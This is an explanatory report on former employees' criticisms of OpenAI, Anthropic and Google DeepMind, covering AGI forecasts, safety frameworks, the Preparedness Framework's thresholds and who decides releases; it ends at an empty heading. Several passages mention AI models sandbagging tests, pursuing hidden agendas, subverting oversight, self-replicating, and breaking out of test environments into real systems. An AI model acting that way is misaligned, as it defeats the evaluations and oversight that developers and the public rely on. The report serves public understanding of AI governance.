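# Former Insiders' Criticisms of AI Labs' Preparedness and Governance

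## AI labs, their safety frameworks and the people who leave

Since 2024, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that these companies have no adequate plan for the AI they are building, and that competition keeps them from slowing down. Some of these critics did safety research, and others worked on policy or communications. All three companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start it, makes Claude.

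The labs are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of it. Either could do great damage if it pursued the wrong goals, so the labs employ people to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Several of the critics had jobs in alignment.

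### How soon the labs expect AGI

The labs' forecasts for AGI differ partly because they share no common test for it. When OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reporters asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether it could herald AGI. "I think it might be about this model," Brockman answered, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). About seven weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, still placed AGI two to three years away, in roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a hard test, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon'*, of whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

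Hassabis's own estimate has moved. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, an interview after Google's developer conference, he said he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projected in January 2025 that AI would beat almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a weaker claim in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), saying he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that can do things people cannot.

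OpenAI has also set dates for AI that does AI research. The Decoder reported that it was aiming for a "research intern" by September 2026 and an autonomous researcher by early 2028. On 29 September 2026, Altman declared the intern goal met, according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026). Automating AI research matters more than the other steps because a system that builds its own successors could bring every other date forward. The industry had not reached that point in August 2026, when people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

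These forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in AI. Skeptics see the companies' warnings about their own technology as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to offer shares to the public, as Huamani points out in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But the accuracy of the dates matters less for judging the critics than the fact that lab leaders give them. If a company's leader expects AGI within three years, the company cannot justify lacking a plan by saying it will not need one soon.

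### The safety framework as an if-then rule

A lab can point to its safety framework as evidence that it has prepared. The framework is a written policy on which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published a framework.

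The core of a safety framework is an if-then rule. Suppose a lab worries that a model could break into hospital networks. As a test, it builds twenty mock networks and has the model attack them. The capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, is breaking into five of them without human help. The safeguards are a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's files. The new model breaks into seven, so a named executive has to decide whether to release it with the filter, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back.

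Any of those parts can fail. The testers may miss some of what the model can do. The lab can raise the threshold from five networks to ten. The filter may let through what it should block, and the executive may know that a rival will release a similar model next week. Even an honest test can end in a judgment call. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

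Three frameworks matter most for the cases that follow.

- Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025, the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) began in September 2023, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and now commits the company to publishing safety goals and reports on the risk from its models.
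- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which first appeared in May 2024, is a set of protocols for spotting when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and for limiting the harm it could then do.

The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy voluntary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with the new legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

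GPT-6 Astra shows what can happen when a model reaches a threshold in a lab's safety framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. About two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it did. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them across well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI released Astra that same week, first to a limited number of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow. Crossing even the "Critical" threshold therefore did not prevent the model's release. Whether the rule worked as intended depends on how good the safeguards were, which the release alone does not show.

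### Three things a plan can be

A former employee who says that a lab has no plan can mean at least three things, and the lab can refute one without refuting the others. This report uses its own names, given below, to sort these claims. The critics and companies do not necessarily use them.

A technical plan covers how to keep more capable AI aligned and under human control. It would set out which research has to succeed, by when, and how to tell whether it has. An operating plan covers what the company does, and who decides, when a model crosses a threshold or an emergency occurs. A societal plan covers how jobs, income, institutions and international relations adapt to advanced AI, and no company could carry one out alone.

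A safety framework is mostly an operating plan. Google DeepMind has had one for more than two years and lists four versions of it. It covers severe harm from what models can do, not wages and tax revenue after AGI. Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, discussed those economic questions in the Axios interview. He complained that his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough, and said he had chosen provocative words to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. The framework is evidence against the claim that DeepMind has no procedure for dangerous models, but Hassabis mostly agrees with critics who say nobody has worked out what happens to the job market.

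A lab can also have an operating plan without a technical one. A rule to hold a model back until the safeguards are adequate determines when staff must stop, but not how they are to build the safeguards. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances across companies and countries, has the same gap. Altman and Brockman proposed a form of it on 30 November 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and safeguards would have to be in place before each step up. If rivals signed, there would be more time for the technical work, but someone would still have to do it.

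### Critics, whistleblowers and contracts

Whistleblower law forbids retaliation only for protected disclosures, a category defined by who makes the report, to whom and about what. In everyday speech, "whistleblower" is broader and covers almost anyone who speaks out against an employer. An engineer who sends a regulator evidence of a concealed accident may well qualify for legal protection, but a researcher who resigns and then writes on social media that the whole industry is reckless is a public critic and may have no such protection.

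Companies can set up their own reporting channels. Anthropic has an internal policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and on retaliation against those who report them. In February 2026 the company expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. These channels are more useful to someone who thinks the company is breaking its rules than to someone who thinks the rules are too weak, which is closer to what many of the public critics believe.

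Two contract terms also limit what former staff can say, and people often confuse them. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even without revealing anything confidential. A former researcher who said "They cut testing of the last model from six weeks to one" would be revealing confidential information and would break a non-disclosure agreement. Saying "I no longer trust the people who run the place" would still break a non-disparagement clause, even though it reveals nothing confidential.

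A non-disclosure agreement can prevent former employees from sharing details while leaving them free to express alarm. When a critic sounds vague, the public can't tell whether the critic lacks evidence or is barred by contract from sharing it.

### Weighing what former insiders report

It helps to consider first what a former insider's job let them see. A researcher who ran safety tests knows the results but may not know what the board discussed. A head of communications hears how the leaders explain themselves to the public and might never read a test result. This matters for Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former communications head who complains that there is no plan.

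The kind of plan a former insider means also matters, because someone can be well placed to judge one kind but not another. An alignment researcher, for example, has no special authority on unemployment insurance.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described three years of research there and at OpenAI, charged that both companies care more about beating their rivals than about safety. Budgets and release dates are relevant to the charge, but no single document could settle it. As Huamani recounts, both companies had themselves announced the summer before that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, so that claim, unlike Coxon's, does not rest on a critic's word.

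The last question is what the person gains or loses by speaking. A critic may lose friends, references and the value of any shares, but may gain an audience or a job with a campaign group. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Executives who answer the critics while preparing a stock market listing have interests too. These interests don't make a claim true or false, but they affect how much corroboration a careful reader will want.

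Even with good answers to all four questions, the sample would still be subject to a selection effect. Satisfied staff rarely make public statements, so the people on the record differ systematically from those who are not. If 40 of a lab's 2,000 staff think the leadership is reckless, and ten of those leave and say so, reporters have ten insiders on one side and nobody on the other. The public record would be the same if 1,000 thought so but contracts, shares and loyalty to colleagues kept all except ten of them quiet.

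The number of critics is therefore weak evidence that their view is either rare or widespread, and the content of their reports matters more. Current employees who speak up under their own names help somewhat, since they risk their jobs. Two at Anthropic agreed with Coxon's post, which is some evidence that other staff share the view, but far less than a staff survey would provide.

### The cases by date

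These are the main events alongside Hunter-Torricke's charge. Some are statements by staff, and others are changes the companies made to their own promises.

- May 2024: Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned and charged that safety had taken second place to products.
- May 2024: Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing staff from criticizing the company, on pain of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms.
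- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.
- February 2025: Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance.
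- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version, as GovAI recalls, had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

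## Dex Hunter-Torricke: a former communications head says there is no plan

Dex Hunter-Torricke ran communications at Google DeepMind and now campaigns against the industry he used to promote. "There is no plan," he wrote in February 2026. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* reported the remark alongside the resignation of an Anthropic safety researcher. Hunter-Torricke was writing mainly about what happens to jobs, wealth, world politics and the climate if AI models work, rather than about the safety of the models themselves.

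### From the United Nations to Google DeepMind

Hunter-Torricke began his career at the United Nations, where he wrote speeches for the office of Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, according to *Dex Hunter-Torricke*, a speaker biography from Bits & Pretzels. He joined Google in 2011 as a speechwriter for its senior executives, then wrote speeches for Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook and ran communications at SpaceX. He moved to Google DeepMind in 2023.

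TIME, which interviewed him several times for a profile, traces his doubts about the industry to 2015. That year he flew to New York with Zuckerberg, who was about to address world leaders at the United Nations. By Hunter-Torricke's account, Zuckerberg asked him on the plane what exactly the U.N. was. (Facebook's parent company, Meta, declined to comment.) The two also argued about a book Zuckerberg had recommended, Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which holds that violence has declined over history. Hunter-Torricke thought the book ignored how fragile the institutions behind that progress were.

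About eight years before he joined an AI lab, Hunter-Torricke already thought that tech leaders misread the world outside their field. He kept working for them anyway because he thought he could do more good inside the system than outside it.

### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023, governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first international AI summit. Hunter-Torricke had spent months working on the event for DeepMind and had high hopes for it, but it ended with only a few non-binding agreements. He told TIME that the tech companies had pushed to keep the summit focused on speculative and technical risks rather than on what AI would do to societies. He was also frustrated that companies, including Google, had offered officials the prospect of economic growth while arguing that it was too early for onerous regulation. A Google spokesperson replied that the summit had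 led to important conversations about safety and introduced frameworks the company still builds on.

Hunter-Torricke thought the Bletchley agenda was wrong to focus on technical risks, such as a model escaping human control. Alignment researchers want governments to take those risks seriously, so one of them could have left pleased with the agenda and worried only that the promises were weak.

He also says that raising concerns inside the company about Google's business with the Israeli government during the war in Gaza was "essentially off the table". Google calls this false and says employees are welcome to express their views. Neither side has offered evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right.

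### When he left

Accounts of when he left differ by a year. According to TIME, he decided to leave in October 2024 and told colleagues he would write a book during a year-long non-compete period that kept him off the job market. He writes in his own essay that he left Big Tech in October 2025, and City AM also reports that he left DeepMind that month.

The two dates are consistent if the first is when he decided to leave and the second is when his non-compete ended. British employers often keep departing staff on the payroll during a non-compete, and if DeepMind did so, he could truthfully say he left in 2025. His next post is also consistent with a 2025 departure. He joined the board of the UK finance ministry on 1 October 2025 for an initial three years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor enhances Treasury Board by introducing cutting-edge technology expertise* (2025), which lists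 his last job as DeepMind's head of global communications and marketing.

None of these accounts gives his last working day. If he stopped work soon after deciding to leave, his knowledge of DeepMind was more than a year old when he published his criticism. He had also spent less than two years at the lab when he made that decision.

### Where the sentence stands in the essay

Hunter-Torricke's essay *Another Future is Possible* announced the launch of the Center for Tomorrow, a London-based nonprofit, on 17 February 2026. The part about jobs ends with the line "There is no plan." Just before that line, he writes that government safety nets are nowhere near adequate, and that the political class now facing AI is the one that mishandled globalization, the 2008 financial crisis, social media and Covid. He then says he has spent nearly two decades in rooms with the people who are supposed to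 be planning for the future. Most of those years came before he worked at an AI lab.

Later in the essay he describes the people he met in those rooms. He found the technology industry convinced that every problem has a technological solution. Politicians answered each challenge with a narrow rule that was obsolete before it passed. A few months before he wrote the essay, a major European leader asked him what an AI agent was. A British member of parliament complained that voters elect people to fix potholes and then expect them to solve the problems of civilization. Hunter-Torricke replied that politicians weren't good at fixing potholes either. UN officials understood the scale of the trouble but could do little more than make gestures.

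In the terms set out earlier, he is saying that there is no societal plan. He doesn't discuss alignment methods, capability thresholds or what a lab does when a model fails a test. He criticized the companies more directly when he told TIME that his former bosses had no strategies for what was coming, but he was again referring to mass job losses, geopolitical upheaval and environmental damage.

DeepMind's safety framework, which came out while he was its communications head, therefore does little to rebut him.

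### Jobs, wealth, geopolitics and climate

His economic argument starts from the premise that AI can substitute for mental work in general. When factories automated, workers could move into offices. If AI also gets better at whatever people retrain for, he argues, they will no longer have that kind of alternative. Citing the head of the International Monetary Fund, he says 60% of jobs in advanced economies are vulnerable to displacement. City AM describes the same estimate as the share of roles exposed to disruption, which is a weaker claim. For example, an accountant whose software now does half the bookkeeping is exposed, but may keep the job and take on more clients.

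Hunter-Torricke accepts that the productivity gains will be real, but sees "no automatic mechanism" that would turn them into shared prosperity. For example, a company might take in $100 million a year, pay $60 million of it in wages and keep $40 million. If AI software costing $10 million a year lets it cut wages to $20 million, the company keeps $70 million and the AI supplier collects $10 million. The workers lose $40 million a year, although the company produces as much as before.

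Economists would point to several ways the money might flow back. Rivals with the same software could force prices down, which helps customers. The workers could find other jobs, or a government could tax the profits and pay for support. Hunter-Torricke thinks AI will keep the workers from finding other jobs, and that no government has prepared the taxes and support. How right he is about jobs depends on how general AI becomes and how fast, and working in communications at DeepMind gave him no special way of knowing that.

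He predicts that by mid-century an elite with AI-enhanced abilities and longer lives could exist alongside a majority that has permanently lost ground. He argues that countries without leading AI companies would have to accept the terms of countries that have them, and that poorer countries would lose the chance to develop by selling services abroad. In his view, middle-class office workers have kept democracies stable, so their decline would help demagogues. He adds that AI targeting systems are already changing war by producing recommendations faster than people can properly check them.

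He argues that even a successful AI boom would worsen climate change, because growth uses energy and materials. By his figures, data centers use 1–2% of the world's electricity now and will use 8% by 2030. Carbon capture removes about 50 million tonnes a year, roughly 0.1% of the more than 40 billion tonnes emitted. He acknowledges that AI could speed up work on solar power and batteries, but he thinks the obstacles to a low-carbon economy are political and economic.

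The essay is most convincing about how existing wealth is shared. Hunter-Torricke writes that the world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, but that rich countries will not provide the $1.3 trillion a year that poorer countries need to adapt to climate change. The $1.3 trillion is a little over 1% of world output. If governments will not share that much now, a larger economy doesn't ensure that they would share more. His forecasts for 2050 are far more speculative, and the case for a societal plan doesn't depend on them.

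### Fusion, cures and who should write the plan

Hunter-Torricke told TIME that when AI leaders did talk about the future, they kept returning to the same examples: nuclear fusion, travel to the stars, new materials, and a cure for every disease. He came to think their planning went little further. He named Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, among those who talked this way.

Such examples describe what AI might produce, but not who would own a fusion plant or how a laid-off paralegal would pay the electricity bill. Hunter-Torricke also doubts the timing. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory achieved the first net energy gain from fusion, and he cites the laboratory's director as saying that a full-scale commercial plant is "probably decades" away. Still, executives repeat their best examples in speeches, and a speechwriter hears many of them, so the repetition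 is good evidence of how the leaders chose to present AI but weaker evidence that nobody at the companies was studying the economic effects.

DeepMind gave TIME no quotable response, but a spokesperson disputed Hunter-Torricke's central argument, saying that the company had always given a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits and that its mission was to build advanced AI safely and for the benefit of humanity. This addresses his statement that he "only told half the story" while he worked in tech, but the spokesperson didn't identify a plan for jobs or for sharing the gains.

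Hunter-Torricke doesn't want DeepMind to write a plan either. He told TIME that Hassabis had been a very responsible leader, and that he had no blueprint for a post-scarcity economy and probably shouldn't have one, because the choice shouldn't belong to him or to the labs. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Hassabis had since given up the chief executive's title to become chairman.

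This concession changes the accusation, because if the labs shouldn't design the new economy, they can't be at fault for having no design. The remaining charge is that they are pressing ahead while nobody else has one either, and that they lobbied against major regulation as they did so. A lab could answer that governments are free to start planning at any time. Hunter-Torricke would presumably reply that the companies control the pace of development and helped keep the subject out of the discussions at Bletchley.

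### TIME's objections to the messenger

The TIME profile is openly skeptical of Hunter-Torricke. He spent more than a decade crafting messages he now calls misleading, and he belongs to the wealthy elite he criticizes. He kept his concerns from the public for years, then voiced them as he launched a nonprofit. He also has a book coming out and is considering a run for parliament. Some of the nonprofit's seed money comes from Tom Hunter, a businessman whose niece he married, but Hunter-Torricke won't disclose how much. He responds that people should want someone who understands how tech leaders operate.

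His interests conflict. The center takes no money from Big Tech, and a communications executive who attacks former employers gives up well-paid work. He is also a non-executive member of the Treasury board. According to HM Treasury, non-executive members oversee the ministry's work and advise it, so he was already advising part of the government when he wrote that governments were unprepared. The essay doesn't mention this post, which gives him a view of one institution that might help write a societal plan.

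The non-disclosure agreement is a bigger weakness in his evidence. He told TIME he did not intend to break it, and he avoided questions that might have led him to reveal private information. TIME concludes that he is not a whistleblower. He has produced no memo, budget or minutes, so readers can't check his account of what he heard at DeepMind against the company's records. His main claim has to rest on public information.

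TIME also describes the center's grand plan as "mostly a plan to make a plan" for now. At the center's London launch two days after the essay, Hunter-Torricke said it would offer tools, reports, podcasts and leadership training, according to Research Live's *We are entering ‘the most disruptive moment in history’* (2026). The essay does propose taxing companies that profit from AI, supporting displaced workers, and creating a "Global Marshall Plan" through which rich countries would share technology and money with the rest. He concedes that none of this is realistic now and that he doesn't have the answers.

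His position on universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, shows how unsettled his program is. In the essay, Hunter-Torricke recommends it "in many contexts", but TIME reports that he dismisses it as unworkable at scale. According to RTÉ's *Future of AI*, he told an Irish radio show a week after the launch that the intention was good but no such scheme had been properly tested. He also said that a society living on subsistence payments while a few people grew rich would not be a good future. These views are compatible if basic income is part of an eventual answer that nobody yet knows how to deliver, but he hasn't spelled that out.

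Hunter-Torricke told TIME that he doesn't know the answer to 99% of these questions, and he called this the hardest transition in history. Leaders who are equally stuck could say the same, which makes the lack of a plan look less like negligence. He can still be right that there is no plan, even though he doesn't have one himself.

### What a communications head can know

If DeepMind had had a detailed proposal for sharing the gains from AI, Hunter-Torricke would probably have known about it, because someone would have had to explain it to journalists and ministers. He recalls only fusion and cures, which is some evidence that no such proposal existed. He could still have missed a confidential study by the company's economists, or anything begun after he left.

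Hunter-Torricke is in a much weaker position to judge technical safety. Before a release, testers might tell a lab's communications team that the model stayed below the threshold for cyberattacks. The head of communications could announce this without ever learning that the testers had four days when they wanted three weeks, or that two of them disagreed about the result. A communications head could report pressure to soften a statement, which would be valuable evidence, but Hunter-Torricke has not publicly described such a case. His testimony also has little bearing on DeepMind's published plan for technical safety, which came out after he had decided to leave.

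### David Duvenaud's testimony in Canada

David Duvenaud had access that Hunter-Torricke lacked. He is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who spent a sabbatical at Anthropic, according to *David Duvenaud*, a biography from the research training program MATS. His CV dates the job from June 2023 to October 2024, the month Hunter-Torricke decided to leave DeepMind. Duvenaud led a team of five that built tests Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The tests checked whether a model could pursue a hidden agenda, for instance by subverting human oversight. Such tests matter to any safety framework because a model that can fail a test on purpose may never appear to cross a threshold.

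On 9 March 2026, Hunter-Torricke appeared before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, speaking for himself. According to the official transcript, *Evidence* (2026), he agreed with another witness that very capable models raise serious risks to security and human control. He also said that AI is on track to match or beat people in almost all important white-collar and decision-making roles over the next five to ten years, and to make almost everyone economically obsolete somewhat later.

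When a member asked about this, Hunter-Torricke replied that lab leaders were saying "loud and clear, that there's no plan here", according to the openparliament.ca record. This was his summary of their position, and he had given the committee two quotations to support it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked how people would survive economically, had answered, "I don't know; neither does anyone else." Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that AI would eventually become so cheap and effective that comparative advantage would no longer apply, and the current economic setup would then stop making sense.

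Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking people will always find work. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still gains by hiring one, because it frees the lawyer to spend more time on law. This argument assumes the lawyer's time is scarce. If the lawyer is an AI and a company can run another copy for less than an assistant's wage, the company has no reason to hire the assistant. Amodei was conceding that the argument may fail, which is a larger admission than saying that some jobs will disappear.

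Duvenaud had also asked engineers at the company what they would do once they succeeded and had no jobs. Some expected to spend the day clicking "accept suggestion", and others looked forward to a vacation. He told the committee that these conversations had "kind of radicalized" him, and that no one had really thought it through. These are anecdotes from one workplace, and the leaders' statements carry more weight because anyone can look them up. Duvenaud stressed that none of this was a secret insider opinion.

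Duvenaud has a professional interest in the subject, because he now studies how to keep states and institutions serving people after AGI. But his testimony strengthens Hunter-Torricke's main claim, because he reached the same conclusion from a different job at a different lab, and based it largely on public statements. His testimony does not extend the claim to technical safety. He was well placed to tell the committee if Anthropic had no technical plan, but in these remarks he chose to talk about the economy and democracy.

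The two men disagree about the remedy. Hunter-Torricke wants governments to tax the gains from AI and share them out, which assumes that governments will still answer to their citizens. Duvenaud expects them to become much less responsive. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that states now invest in education partly because they need skilled workers, and that once machines do the work, the money will go to data centers, power plants and robotic factories. If he is right, a plan written after the jobs have gone would come too late, because the people who needed it would no longer have the bargaining power to make a government carry it out.

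## OpenAI: departing safety staff and the Preparedness Framework

Duvenaud and Hunter-Torricke spoke mainly about jobs and governments, but the people who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 were more worried about the technical work, which some of them had run. The company had begun with an unusually definite technical plan, with a budget and a deadline.

### Superalignment and Jan Leike

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that the system could be trusted, and then run it at large scale to align its successors. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

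That promise covered a share of a fixed stock, so it was smaller than it sounds. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a promise and a million three years later. A fifth of the original stock is 20,000 chips, or 2% of the later total. Unnamed sources told Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting even its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

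Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, ten months after the launch. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to devote far more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

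Leike, who had helped write OpenAI's technical plan, complained that the company had given it too few resources. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to seek corroboration, and OpenAI's records of how it allocated chips would provide it. In his reply, Altman at least agreed that the company was doing too little on safety.

OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other research groups. John Schulman, a company co-founder, took over as scientific lead for alignment. Less than three months later, he left for Anthropic too.

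### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who had risked his shares to be free to criticize the company, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left. He estimated that their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. He described the departures as individuals giving up, not an organized walkout.

This is one person's estimate, made after he had left, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Someone who trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb recipes works on safety, but perhaps not on the long-term risks of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, which doesn't address the number. If the estimate is roughly right, losing 14 of 30 specialists within months would hurt any research program, whatever their reasons for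 leaving, though it would not show that the remaining 16 lacked a plan.

### Brundage and Adler

Miles Brundage made the broadest of these criticisms in October 2024, when he said that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't ready either. He used "ready" to mean roughly able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for people's benefit, so his criticism covers technical, operational and societal plans.

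Brundage also made two qualifications that people who quote him tend to leave out. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find his statement controversial, and he treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question. The statement is therefore more damning if AGI is close than if it is years away, and he left that timing open.

Brundage said he was leaving partly to publish more freely and be less biased. OpenAI dissolved his AGI Readiness team when he left. The team's economists moved to a group under the new chief economist, and the other members joined existing teams.

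Steven Adler left a few weeks later, after four years of safety work that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and gave his reasons in January 2025. He called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside." He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Even a lab that wanted to be careful, he argued, would face rivals who could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up.

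Little of this criticism concerns OpenAI's operating plan, the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published in December 2023. Most of the commitments in it are open to inspection.

### What the framework covers

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, that means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a "tracked category", a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Even if a slow loss of office jobs caused economic losses that large, it would have trouble meeting that last condition.

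Three risks qualify in the current version, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
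| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for instance by achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs strong security while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it, because it could do damage without being released if someone steals it or it acts on its own.

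OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track in this way. These include a model's ability to survive and copy itself without permission, undermine its safeguards, and "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's own staff do most of the testing. They begin with automated tests, each with a preset warning score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Its warning score is 31%, about what a strong human virologist achieves, and Astra scored 56%. If the automated results are unclear, staff can add slower work such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to break the model.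 The framework also provides for outside evaluators, but only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and such testing is "available and feasible".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Adler objected on X that the company's list of changes left out a weakening: it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not. The framework's text supports his objection. It now mentions fine-tuning as something to do where the expected level of access calls for it, such as when OpenAI will release the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), and the change log doesn't list this change. OpenAI still requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never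 refuses, which partly makes up for the change, but it concedes in Astra's system card that fine-tuning might bring out more than its tests found.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group uses judgment as well as scores to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reads a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model, test further or change the terms of release.

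The committee only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members and chair, and OpenAI states that leaders can act without the committee, which has no power to "filibuster". If the committee wanted six more weeks of testing, Altman could launch immediately without breaking the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee could reverse his decision if it learned of the disagreement.

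The framework gives no safety official the power to stop a release against the wishes of the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. One can defend this arrangement, since somebody has to be answerable for the decision and a committee with a veto can also decide badly. OpenAI promises to record the committee's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

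The emergency provisions are thin. If a severe risk develops suddenly, staff can ask the committee for an urgent review, and its chair should coordinate with the leadership. The 2025 version also prioritized continuous attempts to break the safeguards over safety drills. Those attempts can expose a failing filter, but they won't show whether the only engineer able to shut down a cluster can't be reached.

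### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI can also relax its requirements in response to a competitor. If a rival released a model with no filter that would guide anyone through an attack on a power grid, attackers would use that model. OpenAI's strict filter would then prevent little harm while still obstructing paying customers.

In that situation, OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back that up.

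The last condition requires little when the rival has no safeguards, so most of the protection depends on OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk. The duty to announce the change is more useful because it gives outsiders something to dispute.

A similar result is possible in an ordinary release. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it weighs is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival can therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without anyone formally lowering the standard, and the framework does not require OpenAI to notify the public when this happens. This builds the pressure that Adler described into OpenAI's procedure. When OpenAI released Astra, it did not cite the rival clause but argued that its safeguards were strong enough.

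### Astra and the Critical threshold

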